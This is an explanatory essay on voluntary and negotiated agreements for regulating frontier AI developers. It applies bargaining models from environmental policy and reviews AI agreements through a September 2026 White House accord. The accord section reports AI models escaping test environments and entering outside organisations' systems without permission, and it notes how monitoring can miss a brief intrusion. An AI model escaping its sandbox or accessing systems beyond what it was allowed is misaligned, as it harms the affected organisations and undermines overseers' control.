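# Obstacles to Negotiated and Voluntary Agreements in Regulating Frontier AI Development

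## What negotiated and voluntary agreements are

In a voluntary agreement, a firm commits to limits or safeguards that the law does not require. European governments made many such agreements in the 1980s and 1990s, mainly to reduce industrial pollution. In *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union*, a survey for the OECD, Börkey and Lévêque (1998) reported 312 agreements between public authorities and industry in the European Union, about two thirds of them in Germany and the Netherlands. The number of new agreements each year rose from 6 in 1981 to more than 45 in 1995.

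Since 2023, governments have used the same instrument with frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the current highest level of general capability. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) describes these models as able to reason through complex problems, write software and power agents that use digital tools on their own. Officials worry that someone could use the models to attack infrastructure or build a biological weapon, and that developers could lose control of them.

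The word "voluntary" refers only to the decision to join. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel on climate science, counts an agreement as voluntary if nobody compels firms to enter it, even if joining or refusing brings rewards or penalties. Firms that join may not be free to leave. A Dutch firm that joins a pollution agreement signs a contract that a civil court can enforce, while German agreements are almost never legally binding.

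### Three kinds of agreement

The usual classification, found in the OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2000), turns on who writes the terms.

A unilateral commitment is a promise that a firm or an industry drafts for itself. The best-known pollution example is Responsible Care, which the Canadian chemical industry began in 1984, during a period of major accidents at chemical plants. It spread to more than thirty countries. In Canada, a team of two industry people and two outsiders checks whether each plant follows the codes of practice, but does not measure its emissions. The French version relied on firms' own reports. The AI counterpart is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Wildeford's *The promises and perils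 of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, lists others from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42.

In a public voluntary programme, the government sets the terms and firms choose whether to accept them. Under the European Union's Eco-Management and Auditing Scheme, which began in 1993, a firm sets up an environmental management system, submits it to outside verification and may then advertise that it takes part. Some programmes also offer financial incentives. Denmark let energy-intensive firms pay a lower carbon tax if they made every energy-saving investment that an audit found would pay for itself within a few years. A firm that broke the agreement owed the full tax, backdated. For AI, the closest example is the voluntary code of conduct that the G7 governments issued for developers in October 2023,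 which the law firm Hogan Lovells lists alongside 11 guiding principles.

In a negotiated agreement, a government and firms work out the terms together. In April 1993, the association of Dutch chemical companies signed one with several ministries and local authorities that set emission targets for 1995, 2000 and 2010. The targets came from a process involving parliament, so the parties negotiated the means and timetable for meeting them. Of 125 firms, 114 joined. In most such agreements, the government promises in return not to introduce new legislation unless the firms miss the target.

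The White House commitments of July 2023 are another example. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed, among other things, to internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. According to the text of the commitments, *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), they covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

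The European Commission has observed that people usually also use "agreement" for what are legally unilateral commitments by industry. On paper, the 2023 document is a unilateral commitment, since it lists what companies will do. But it counts as negotiated because the White House convened the companies and agreed on the list with them.

### The main AI agreements

| Date | Agreement | Kind | What firms undertook |
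|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Negotiated | Red-teaming and other safeguards for new models |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Negotiated, with each firm writing its own policy | To publish a safety framework |
| 2024 and 2026 | Government testing agreements | Negotiated, firm by firm | To give government testers access to models |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Public programme tied to a statute | To follow a set way of meeting the EU's AI Act |
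| September 2026 | White House accord | Negotiated | Internal controls and outside audits |
| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Statement of values | No specific action |

The last entry shows how little substance an "agreement" can have. In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, and urged them to keep the technology under human control. The Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, then developed ten principles in confidential talks with participants and published them on 4 December. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises them: AI should serve people and the environment and be safe, honest and transparent by design; humans should stay accountable where the stakes are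 highest; caution at the frontier is common sense; and people should share the technology's benefits and burdens fairly.

Accounts differ on whether companies signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, followed the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft "signatories", but said it was unclear whether the principles are binding. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names companies only as contributors, and the foundation says it does not aim "to prescribe a regulatory system". On Ditchley's account, no company has promised to do anything specific, so no one could show that a company had broken a commitment, and the principles barely meet the definition of a voluntary agreement. They may still matter as a standard against which critics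 can later judge a company.

### Who bargains, and for whom

These agreements are between developers, sometimes joined by suppliers such as the chipmaker Nvidia, and executive bodies (the White House, the European Commission and government testing institutes). An executive can negotiate and sign quickly, but in most countries only a legislature can pass the law that would replace the deal, and the legislature usually takes no part in the negotiations. Authority is especially divided in the United States, where an agreement with the federal government does not settle what the states will require of a developer. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported in September 2026 that President Trump opposed federal AI legislation and that Congress was at an impasse, while state legislatures continued to make their own rules on chatbots, automated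 decisions and other matters.

The people who would suffer from an accident take no part in the negotiations. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Those people are too many and too scattered to bargain for themselves. *Voluntary Approaches*, a late-1990s policy brief from the Research Network on Market-Based Instruments for Sustainable Development, treats this as a reason for government to contract with polluters on their behalf. The brief adds that government may do this badly because it doesn't know how much abatement costs, because its officials pursue votes or bureaucratic power, or because interest groups capture it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made a similar point about those left out after the September 2026 accord, telling NPR that the costs of developers' unsafe decisions are "borne by the American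 people".

### Outside options and the bargaining range

A party's outside option is what it gets if the talks fail, and it will refuse any deal that leaves it worse off than that. The Research Network's brief lists three gains that can make an agreement worth its cost to a polluting firm: savings on energy, materials, staff or finance; customers who will pay more for a greener product; and the avoided cost of a law. The firm will do no more under an agreement than these gains together justify. For frontier developers, avoiding the cost of a law probably matters most, since many of the safeguards at issue protect people other than their customers.

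Suppose a government wants a developer to spend more on safeguards, and each dollar spent is worth a dollar to the public. If talks fail, the government will pass a law requiring $50 million of safeguards. Paperwork and delay will cost the developer another $10 million, bringing its total loss to $60 million. The government will get safeguards worth $50 million, but drafting, passing and enforcing the law will cost it the equivalent of $20 million, leaving a net benefit of $30 million.

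The developer will therefore agree to spend up to 60, and the government will accept 30 or more, so the bargaining range runs from 30 to 60. The range is 30 wide because doing without the law saves the developer 10 and the government 20. An even split puts the deal at 45, where each is 15 better off than under the law. The split need not be even, since a government in a hurry for an announcement will settle lower and a developer that badly wants certainty will go higher.

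A deal at 45 gives the public less protection than the 50 the law would have required, but the government is still better off because it has saved its 20. The public also gains if that 20 was mostly years of delay before the law took effect, but if it was mostly political trouble for ministers, they benefit from the deal while the public is worse off.

### Why both sides might prefer a deal

Defenders usually begin by arguing that these agreements are faster and cheaper than legislation. Bryden et al. (2012) quote a British health secretary who promised that pledges by food and alcohol companies would "secure more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". The cost argument is weaker than it sounds. Börkey and Lévêque point out that a negotiated agreement moves the work of monitoring and sanctioning from public bodies to firms and trade associations, and they knew of no evidence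 that the total cost falls. For AI, speed is the better argument, because models change so much while a bill is in committee.

Agreements also help regulators and firms learn. Many European governments chose agreements for waste management because nobody yet knew which recycling methods would work, and officials needed the firms' help to set realistic targets. In France, an agreement on scrapped cars brought together companies with complementary expertise, and they resolved much of the uncertainty about how to dismantle and recycle vehicles. Regulators of frontier AI are in a similar or worse position.

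Wildeford describes a sequence for AI. First, individual companies write internal policies. Governments and industry then agree on broad goals, and practices that prove workable become the industry norm. Legislators codify these practices if too few firms follow them or the norm proves too weak. The precedent is aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their associations before the Federal Aviation Administration made them rules. A voluntary practice can also gain legal force without a statute. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent look at what comparable companies do, so a safeguard that most developers adopt can become the standard by which a court judges the others.

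Wildeford also gives reasons to doubt that the sequence will finish in time. Aviation had decades, and a company can withdraw from a promise whenever it likes. Engineers could learn from dam failures because those failures were local, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave no second attempt. Wildeford therefore supports agreements as an interim measure, and the argument depends on the later steps being taken. The Biden administration planned such steps in 2023, when it said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. Yet the September 2026 accord was again a substitute for a federal law. Its defenders include Londono (2026), who called it "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* while noting that other questions remained open.

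In *Revisiting the Nature of Regulation*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Sharon Yadin argues that agreement is the core of regulation, not one tool among several. American car-safety rules, for example, rest on earlier agreements between the regulator and the manufacturers' associations, even though they look like commands. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Meta settled with the Federal Trade Commission and accepted privacy reviews of every new product, which in effect rewrote the rules for the largest social network. Yadin counts the 2023 AI commitments as another example and concludes that the choice between hard and soft instruments matters less than scholars suppose, though she acknowledges that not every rule can be negotiated with every firm.

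As Yadin says, passing a statute does not end the bargaining, and the form of the deal may matter little. But what the government can do if talks fail matters a good deal. The car-safety regulator and the Federal Trade Commission both had statutory powers when they negotiated, so they could have issued rules or gone to court if talks had failed. The White House had no comparable AI statute to fall back on in 2023.

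Some critics also object on principle to regulating by agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, Furchtgott-Roth and Arner (2023) doubted that executives summoned to the White House were volunteers at all, and argued that if AI needs rules, Congress should write them in public. German environmental groups and opposition parties made a similar complaint about their government's pollution agreements. The Dutch largely avoided this complaint by involving parliament in setting the targets.

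### What it means for an agreement to fail

The parties may never reach an agreement at all. In the example above, suppose the government is certain that its law would pass and demands at least 30, while the developer puts the chance at one in three and will spend no more than 20. The bargaining range is empty, so the talks stall, even though both sides would gain from a deal if they agreed about the odds.

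A signed agreement can still be weaker than the law it replaced. In 1995 and 1996 German industry promised to cut its energy use per unit of output by 20 per cent by 2005, and the federal government shelved two ordinances, on waste heat and energy audits. Critics calculated that the promise implied an improvement of 1.2 per cent a year, less than the 1.8 per cent a year by which German energy efficiency had improved from 1970 to 1993. According to the Research Network, industry as a whole had already achieved about 80 per cent of the target when it announced the promise. Industry replied that further savings were harder to find. The dispute is over the baseline, meaning what firms would have done without an agreement. Böhringer and Rutherford note that campaigns for voluntary agreements led several OECD countries to suspend plans for carbon taxes. A later OECD report, also titled *Voluntary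 Approaches for Environmental Policy*, judged the environmental effectiveness of such schemes "often questionable". The comparison is harder to make for AI, because in the United States the federal law that an agreement displaces has existed only as a possibility.

Finally, firms may sign an agreement and not follow it, or may withdraw. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and dropped the promise in 2025. The reversal was easy to see because the promise was specific. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner, citing press reports from the time, noted that the 2023 White House commitments had no deadlines or reporting requirements. Such loose terms can make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a firm has kept its promises.

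## How the threat of legislation sets what firms will accept

In the example above, the developer would spend up to $60 million to avoid a law that would cost it $60 million, because it knew the law would otherwise pass. Firms seldom know this. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) included this uncertainty in what became the standard economic model of these bargains, published the next year as *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In the model, if a regulator and a polluting firm fail to agree, the legislature imposes a law with a fixed probability, p. The firm therefore rejects any agreement that costs more than p times the cost of the law.

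The developer's ceiling in the example is 60p. This is 20 if the law has a one in three chance of passing, as before, and 50 if the chance is five in six, which is as much as the law would have required. The government's floor also falls, from 30 to 30p, assuming it bears its own costs only if the law passes. The bargaining range is therefore 30p to 60p, and it can be empty only if the two sides disagree about p.

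Segerson and Miceli proved that with a single firm, a mutually beneficial agreement always exists, and that a higher p generally brings more abatement (pollution avoided). If p is large enough, the agreement can reach the best level for society, but this isn't guaranteed. In the example, when p is five in six, the developer would go up to 50 but the government would settle for 25. An agreement is less likely with several firms, because each would rather let the others make the cuts that prevent the law. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) examines that problem, which a later section discusses.

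### Bargaining power

Where a deal falls within the range depends on the two sides' relative bargaining power. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) represents this with a number α between 0 and 1. If the regulator has all the bargaining power, α is 1 and the firm ends up at its ceiling. If the firm has it all, α is 0 and the regulator gets only what it could have expected from trying to legislate.

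A deal can benefit both sides even if the law involves no paperwork and costs nothing to pass. Suppose abatement of B is worth B to the public and costs the firm B²/2. Each further unit costs more than the last, and the best level for society is 1, where one more unit costs what it is worth. Suppose also that a law requiring 1 has an even chance of passing. If the firm waits to see whether the law passes, its expected cost is 0.25, whereas agreeing to abate 0.5 would cost it 0.125. The agreement is also better for the public, with a net benefit of 0.375 rather than an expected 0.25. The firm would agree to at most 0.71, and the regulator would accept as little as 0.29.

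These figures take p as given, but officials can change it. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the regulator can make a law more likely by putting effort into gathering evidence and persuading legislators. The more the law would improve on what the firm already does, the more effort is worthwhile, so a firm can weaken the threat by abating a little before the talks begin. Suppose reaching probability p takes the regulator p²/2 of effort. If the firm has done nothing, the regulator aims for p = 0.5, and the firm's ceiling is 0.71 as before. If the firm has already abated 0.2, the regulator aims for only 0.32 and the ceiling falls to 0.59.

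In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, unilateral commitments reduce welfare when they come before a negotiated agreement. They increase it when the regulator can only legislate, because the public then keeps the early abatement even if the bill fails. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that a regulator with little bargaining power might do better if a rule barred it from making agreements. This conclusion is fragile, because unilateral commitments leave welfare unchanged if the regulator's effort affects how strict the law is rather than whether it passes. For frontier AI, the question is whether officials put less work into a bill after seeing a published safety framework.

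Firms don't always do more voluntarily when a law becomes more likely. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, consider an industry that has nobody to bargain with and can only try to do enough that an advocacy group no longer finds it worthwhile to campaign for a law. The law would require abatement of 0.5, and abatement costs the industry the square of the amount abated. Suppose the campaign costs the group 0.05. If the bill has a 15 per cent chance of passing, the industry abates 0.17, which is enough to prevent the campaign. At 50 per cent it would have to abate 0.40, so it prefers to do nothing and risk the law. At 90 per cent the law is nearly certain, so abating 0.44 to avoid it is worthwhile again.

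The dip in the middle arises because the industry cannot undo the improvements it has already made, so the group can keep them and campaign for the rest. In a negotiated agreement, the regulator gives up the bill in return, so Segerson and Miceli's simpler relation between threat and abatement is a better guide there. Lyon and Maxwell offer their result as one reason American companies were cutting greenhouse gas emissions in the early 2000s, when the Bush administration flatly rejected mandatory limits.

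### What the law would contain

In Segerson and Miceli's model, the legislature either passes a law or doesn't. Real legislatures also weaken laws, and firms sometimes break their agreements. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) models both. The players are a regulator who wants what is best for society, a polluting firm, and a legislature. Abatement B costs the firm C(B) and is worth B to the public, so the net benefit is W(B) = B − C(B), which is greatest where the next unit of abatement costs 1.

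If the talks fail, the regulator asks the legislature for a law requiring abatement of L. The deciding legislator cares about public welfare and the firm's contributions, which can be money or campaign work, because both help at the next election. The legislator puts weight λ on welfare, W(L), and 1 − λ on the contributions, x, and so maximises λW(L) + (1 − λ)x. Lobbyists can hardly influence the legislature when λ is near 1, and largely control it when λ is near 0.

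To get a weaker law, the firm has to compensate the legislator for the lost welfare. The smallest sufficient contribution, x(L), is λ/(1 − λ) times the gap between W at the ideal level and W(L). The firm picks the L that minimises its total cost, C(L) + x(L). Weakening the law by one more unit saves the firm C′(L) but lowers welfare by 1 − C′(L), which raises the contribution by λ/(1 − λ) times that loss. The saving and the extra contribution are equal when C′(L) = λ, so the firm stops there.

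If C(B) = B²/2, the ideal level is 1 and the law requires λ. When λ is 0.64, obeying the law costs the firm about 0.205. The firm has also paid about 0.115 in contributions, so its total cost is 0.32. For any λ, the total is λ/2.

The firm's lobbying costs make a good agreement possible. A firm that would otherwise lose 0.32 will spend up to 0.32 on abatement, which is enough for abatement of 0.80. The regulator will accept anything above 0.64, so if a court could enforce the deal, the bargaining range would run from 0.64 to 0.80. Glachant proves that with perfect enforcement the range is never empty, and that every deal inside it does better than the law but falls short of the ideal. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, Glachant (2003) had already found that an agreement always emerges and does better than the law in a model where a green lobby competes with the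 polluters.

### Promises that no court will enforce

In Glachant's model, as in most countries, the agreement is not legally binding. If the firm breaks it, the regulator can only turn to the legislature, so the firm's punishment is the law it would have faced without an agreement, but later. The firm weights that later cost by its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a cost next period matters to it compared with the same cost today. It keeps the agreement only if C(B) ≤ δ[C(L) + x(L)].

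In the worked case, the firm will therefore keep a promise to abate up to √(δλ). The law requires λ, so a deal that the firm keeps can achieve more abatement than the law only if δ is greater than λ. Glachant does not give numerical examples, so the figures above and below are calculated here from the quadratic version of the model, with λ at 0.64.

| Discount factor | Most the firm will keep to | Net benefit to society |
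|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| 0.64 | 0.64 (same as the law) | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The ideal level would give society a net benefit of 0.50. A deal with a perfectly patient firm achieves most of that benefit, but a firm that counts next period's costs at half their value will keep only to a deal that is worse for society than the watered-down law.

Suppose the regulator knows only that the firm's patience, δ, lies between 0.7 and 0.9, with every value equally likely. Its best choice is to ask for 0.67, which even the least patient firm in that range would deliver. If δ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, the safe request drops to 0.57, and the law is better. Asking for 0.64 would match the law if the firm complied, but the chance of that would be only 65 per cent. Glachant's formula slightly undervalues such risky requests, because it counts a broken agreement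 as worth nothing even though a law would follow.

### Signing in order to delay

In this model the firm will sign any agreement, however strict. If the regulator proposes abatement of 0.7 to the impatient firm (δ = 0.5), complying would cost the firm 0.245, and refusing would bring the law at once, at a cost of 0.32. Signing and then doing nothing would delay the law by one period, which discounts its cost to 0.16, so the firm signs and defaults. If the regulator had proposed 0.5, compliance would have cost 0.125, and the firm would have signed and complied.

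A firm that signs only to postpone legislation, which Glachant calls a "delaying" strategy, behaves the same at the signing as one that intends to comply. A signature by itself is therefore almost no evidence of what a firm intends, and a regulator can't test whether a proposal is too demanding by seeing whether the firm will accept it. In Segerson and Miceli's model, where firms carry out what they agree to, acceptance does show that the terms cost less than the expected law.

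Glachant's model assumes that defaulting does not damage a firm's reputation. A real company may lose customers, staff or the trust of officials, and these losses can be added to the calculation. If breaking the agreement meant a further loss of 0.085, the impatient firm would keep the deal at 0.7. If the loss were greater than 0.16, signing in bad faith would leave the firm worse off than refusing, so its signature would be some evidence that it intended to comply. Vague terms make such a loss less likely.

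### Why lobbying can help or hurt an agreement

Lobbyists' influence makes agreements more useful up to a point, because it weakens the law that would otherwise be passed. But that law is also the punishment for breaking the agreement, so weakening it gives firms less reason to comply.

Holding δ at 0.81 shows both effects:

- With λ at 0.9, lobbyists have little influence and the law requires 0.90. The firm will keep to no more than 0.85, so the regulator should legislate.
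- With λ at 0.2, the law requires only 0.20, and the firm will keep a deal at 0.40.
- With λ at 0.04, the law requires next to nothing and the deal reaches 0.18. That is still better than the law, but the gain is smaller than before.

Glachant also finds that, in general, an agreement's advantage over legislation is greatest when lobbying has an intermediate level of influence. The 2004 version of the paper says agreements outperform legislation when the legislature resists lobbying and the firm is patient, or when the legislature yields to lobbying and the firm is impatient. Both results follow from the condition that δ must exceed λ. The version published in 2007, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, concludes more narrowly that non-binding agreements can improve on legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither the firm nor the regulator discounts the future heavily.

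All of these comparisons are with a law that the firm has helped to weaken. With λ at 0.2, the agreement achieves twice what the law would, but less than half of the ideal. A minister could truthfully say that the deal went further than anything the legislature would have passed, and critics could still be right that it was far too weak.

### Agreements when no law is coming

The most that a firm will accept approaches zero as λ or p does. Yet governments still make agreements in such conditions, and firms still join them. Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, use an episode from American climate policy to explain why.

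In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels. Lobbyists had begun planning against it before Clinton took office, in December 1992, and the head of the National Association of Manufacturers helped to organise an alliance of 1,400 lobbies. The alliance won repeated exemptions, and by June the White House, facing defeat in the Senate, had withdrawn the proposal. That October the administration published a Climate Change Action Plan built on subsidies and voluntary programmes. Alden Meyer of the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that there was "no prospect of hammers or sticks to bring us into compliance". The plan aimed to return American greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, but the country missed that target.

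In Segerson and Miceli's model, the agreement comes first and the law is the penalty for refusing it. In 1993, however, the law failed first, leaving the voluntary programmes. Lyon and Maxwell interviewed current and former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), none of whom mentioned a regulatory threat as important in creating such programmes. All said that the agency typically used them where it had no statutory authority to act. Resources (2007), a policy magazine, similarly described American, European and Japanese programmes as mostly aimed at pollutants for which legislative authority might be hard to obtain.

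Firms joined these programmes for modest benefits. Johnson & Johnson, the healthcare company, took part in several. The EPA gave it technical seminars, a directory of rebates and case studies of savings from better lighting, and the Department of Energy supplied software for comparing electric motors. Lyon and Maxwell treat this help as a small subsidy. In their model, the regulator first proposes a pollution tax, which is less likely to pass the more it would cost industry. If the tax fails, the regulator offers a subsidy to any firm that adopts cleaner technology. Because raising public money is costly, the best subsidy is smaller than the harm that a firm's pollution does, and too few firms clean up. Even if raising public money cost nothing and nobody opposed the tax, the tax would work better than the subsidy, because it would also close firms whose profits are smaller than the damage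 they cause.

On this view, an agreement may be weak because officials had nothing to bargain with, not because they bargained badly, and the programme may still be better than doing nothing. Publicity can also put pressure on firms, even without the threat of a new rule. After Congress required companies in 1986 to report their toxic emissions, the publicity alone led Dow, DuPont and Monsanto to start cutting them. By most accounts, the EPA's best-known voluntary programme on toxic pollution began when companies like these asked for official recognition.

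Evidence from the American metal-finishing industry gives some support to the idea that the threat of regulation matters more than a voluntary programme. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2008), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, studied the industry, which had both a voluntary programme and the prospect of formal regulation. *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation*, a brief on the question, reports that voluntary commitments had little effect on emissions, while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly. This evidence comes from one industry with well-understood pollution, but it fits the view of several scholars, noted by Segerson (2018) in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, that voluntary approaches probably work best when backed by a strong threat.

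### Applying the models to frontier AI

For a frontier developer, B is the expected harm prevented by safeguards such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release, protecting it from theft, or holding it back until a problem is fixed. C(B) is what these safeguards cost the developer, and much of that may be lost time. *Both eyes open* (2023) models companies racing to build transformative AI, and includes both a direct cost of safety measures and a speed advantage for companies that skip them.

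The lost time weakens an agreement in a way that Glachant leaves out by assuming that abatement costs the same under an agreement as under a law. Developers that keep an agreement may fall behind those that don't, whereas a law slows every developer it covers. Suppose that a given safeguard costs a developer twice as much when its rivals are free to skip it. With λ at 0.64, even a perfectly patient developer would then keep only to 0.57, less than the law would require. A later section covers how competition affects promises of restraint.

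A law can also benefit developers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. Without regulation, each invests too little in safety, which leaves both worse off. A well-chosen legal minimum can make the technology safer and benefit both companies, which would be willing to pay for it, so the prospect of such a law would not threaten them. But a weak requirement on the second company can lead the first to cut its own safety spending, making the final product less safe than it would be with no rule.

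A threatened law also has to require more than firms already do. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) has a similar division between a model provider and the firms that build on its model. A safety minimum for those firms changes nothing if it is no higher than what they would choose anyway, so the threat of one would extract nothing in a negotiation. B is also harder to measure in the paper's model, because the firms spend less on safety when the provider spends more. A promise from the developer may therefore improve the safety of the final product by less than it appears to.

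#### Short horizons

AI probably differs most from the pollution cases in the discount factor. The delay before punishment is the time a government needs to notice a breach, draft a bill, pass it and begin enforcing it. If a developer values a cost one year away at 80 per cent of the same cost today, its discount factor is 0.8 for a one-year delay, 0.64 for two years and about 0.51 for three. At that rate, with λ at 0.64, an agreement beats the law only if the legislature can respond in less than two years. A developer that expects to replace its current model within months, or thinks the next two years will decide which companies lead the industry, will have a one-year discount factor below 0.8.

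Glachant's model also assumes that the legislature always passes some law, whereas a real one may pass nothing. In *Voluntary management of fisheries under the threat of uncertain legislation*, Stahn distinguishes a policy already in force, which can be applied, from a threatened one, which must first get through a legislative process with an uncertain outcome. Combining the two models shows roughly how much this uncertainty matters. If punishment is two years away and has a one-in-three chance of happening, the developer's limit falls from 0.64 to about 0.37. The next section discusses how likely a federal law looked to American developers in 2026.

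However, a company that has spent heavily on data centres and hopes to sell to governments for decades has reason to care about its record, and may be more patient than its release schedule suggests. Glachant expected the opposite of industries with large, irreversible investments, such as heavy industry and energy production. On this account, they tend to discount the future steeply and lobby effectively, which together should make voluntary agreements common. If frontier developers resemble them, the model predicts frequent agreements that improve somewhat on very weak laws.

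#### Assumptions that fail

In most of these models, the regulator wants what is best for society, so it accepts only deals that are at least as good as legislation. Hansen (1997) dropped that assumption and found that agreements could raise firms' costs and reduce social welfare. An effective legislative veto makes such agreements less likely but doesn't eliminate them. Executive branches made most of the AI agreements described earlier, and legislatures usually have no such veto. An official who wants an announcement before an election may accept a deal that is worse for society than legislation.

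In the models, the benefit of abatement is also known. A tonne of a pollutant does roughly predictable damage, so a regulator can judge what level of abatement is worth its cost. Nobody can say with similar confidence how much a given round of AI testing reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Frontier AI therefore has no agreed equivalent of the ideal level, which is 1 in the worked example, and neither side can be sure whether a proposed law is too strict or too lax. Officials also know less than developers about what safeguards cost, a problem discussed in a later section.

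In Glachant's model, the firm keeps its promise only because the legislature can punish it in a second period. This is reasonable for ordinary pollution, because if a chemical plant misses its target, the damage is limited and the government can impose a law the following year. But if an AI developer skips a safeguard and causes an irreversible catastrophe, a law passed afterwards comes too late to protect anyone, and the developer may no longer exist to obey it. The developer has its own reasons to avoid that outcome, but the threat of legislation adds little to them. For harms of this kind, a government would need to check the safeguards before a model is released.

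## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an agreement on frontier AI at the White House. Congress had passed no law on the subject, and Trump did not want one. The accord is therefore a good test of what a government can get from developers when the threat of legislation is weak.

The accord followed a summer of security incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes disclosures by three of the six signatories. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which their models also got beyond their test environments. Several developers called for slower frontier development, and Anthropic's chief executive,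 Dario Amodei, was the most insistent. On the day of the signing, as Duball notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the best-known incident.

Congressional elections were five weeks away, and voters were worried about AI. The administration needed a response but did not want to regulate. Vice President JD Vance said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). After meeting the executives, Trump told reporters that "there should be tremendous self-regulation", as quoted in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026). In the models of the previous section, a regulator threatens a law to get more out of firms, but Trump had disavowed that threat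 before anyone signed the accord.

### The text

The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, and not for machines that surpass human beings. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

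Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The companies that train and deploy frontier models should, under the accord, set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not hack or "access technical systems in unintended ways".
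2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone in the first three layers and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The last part of the first layer responds directly to the summer's incidents. The rest resembles the system in banks and large manufacturers, where one group runs the controls, a second checks them, and outside auditors check both.

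The third layer, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length, has auditors check whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The auditors therefore compare the controls with the company's own intentions. Suppose a developer designs its monitoring to raise an alarm when an agent has spent an hour on an outside network. If an agent breaks into a system and leaves within ten minutes, no alarm sounds, and an auditor could correctly find that the monitoring operated as intended. None of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company has to stop training a model or hold back its release.

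In Mascellino's account of the text, companies "should" establish the four layers, which reads as advice to an industry, though the signatories did commit themselves to the measures. The White House commitments of 2023 were meant to last until regulation arrived, so their signatories wrote as if it was coming. The 2026 accord says only that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations.

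The accord sets no penalty for a breach, and no government body is responsible for looking for one. Companies do not have to publish their auditors' findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and safety advocates replied that this is not the same as enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would catch people who used AI for harm. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can sue companies for deceiving the public, so it is best placed to act when a developer breaks a public promise. But even the commission would probably find it hard to build a case on a page of statements about what companies should do.

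The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. In effect, they left most of the first layer's substance for themselves to decide later.

### The same day in the Senate

Two senators tried to pass AI bills on 29 September, but objections from other senators stopped both. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill requiring access to AI models 45 days before their release, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked it to pass another bill, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

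Under Warner's bill, but not under the accord, a developer might have to hold a finished model for up to 45 days, which is a long time in a business where companies replace their best models every few months. A law would at least have imposed the wait on every developer it covered.

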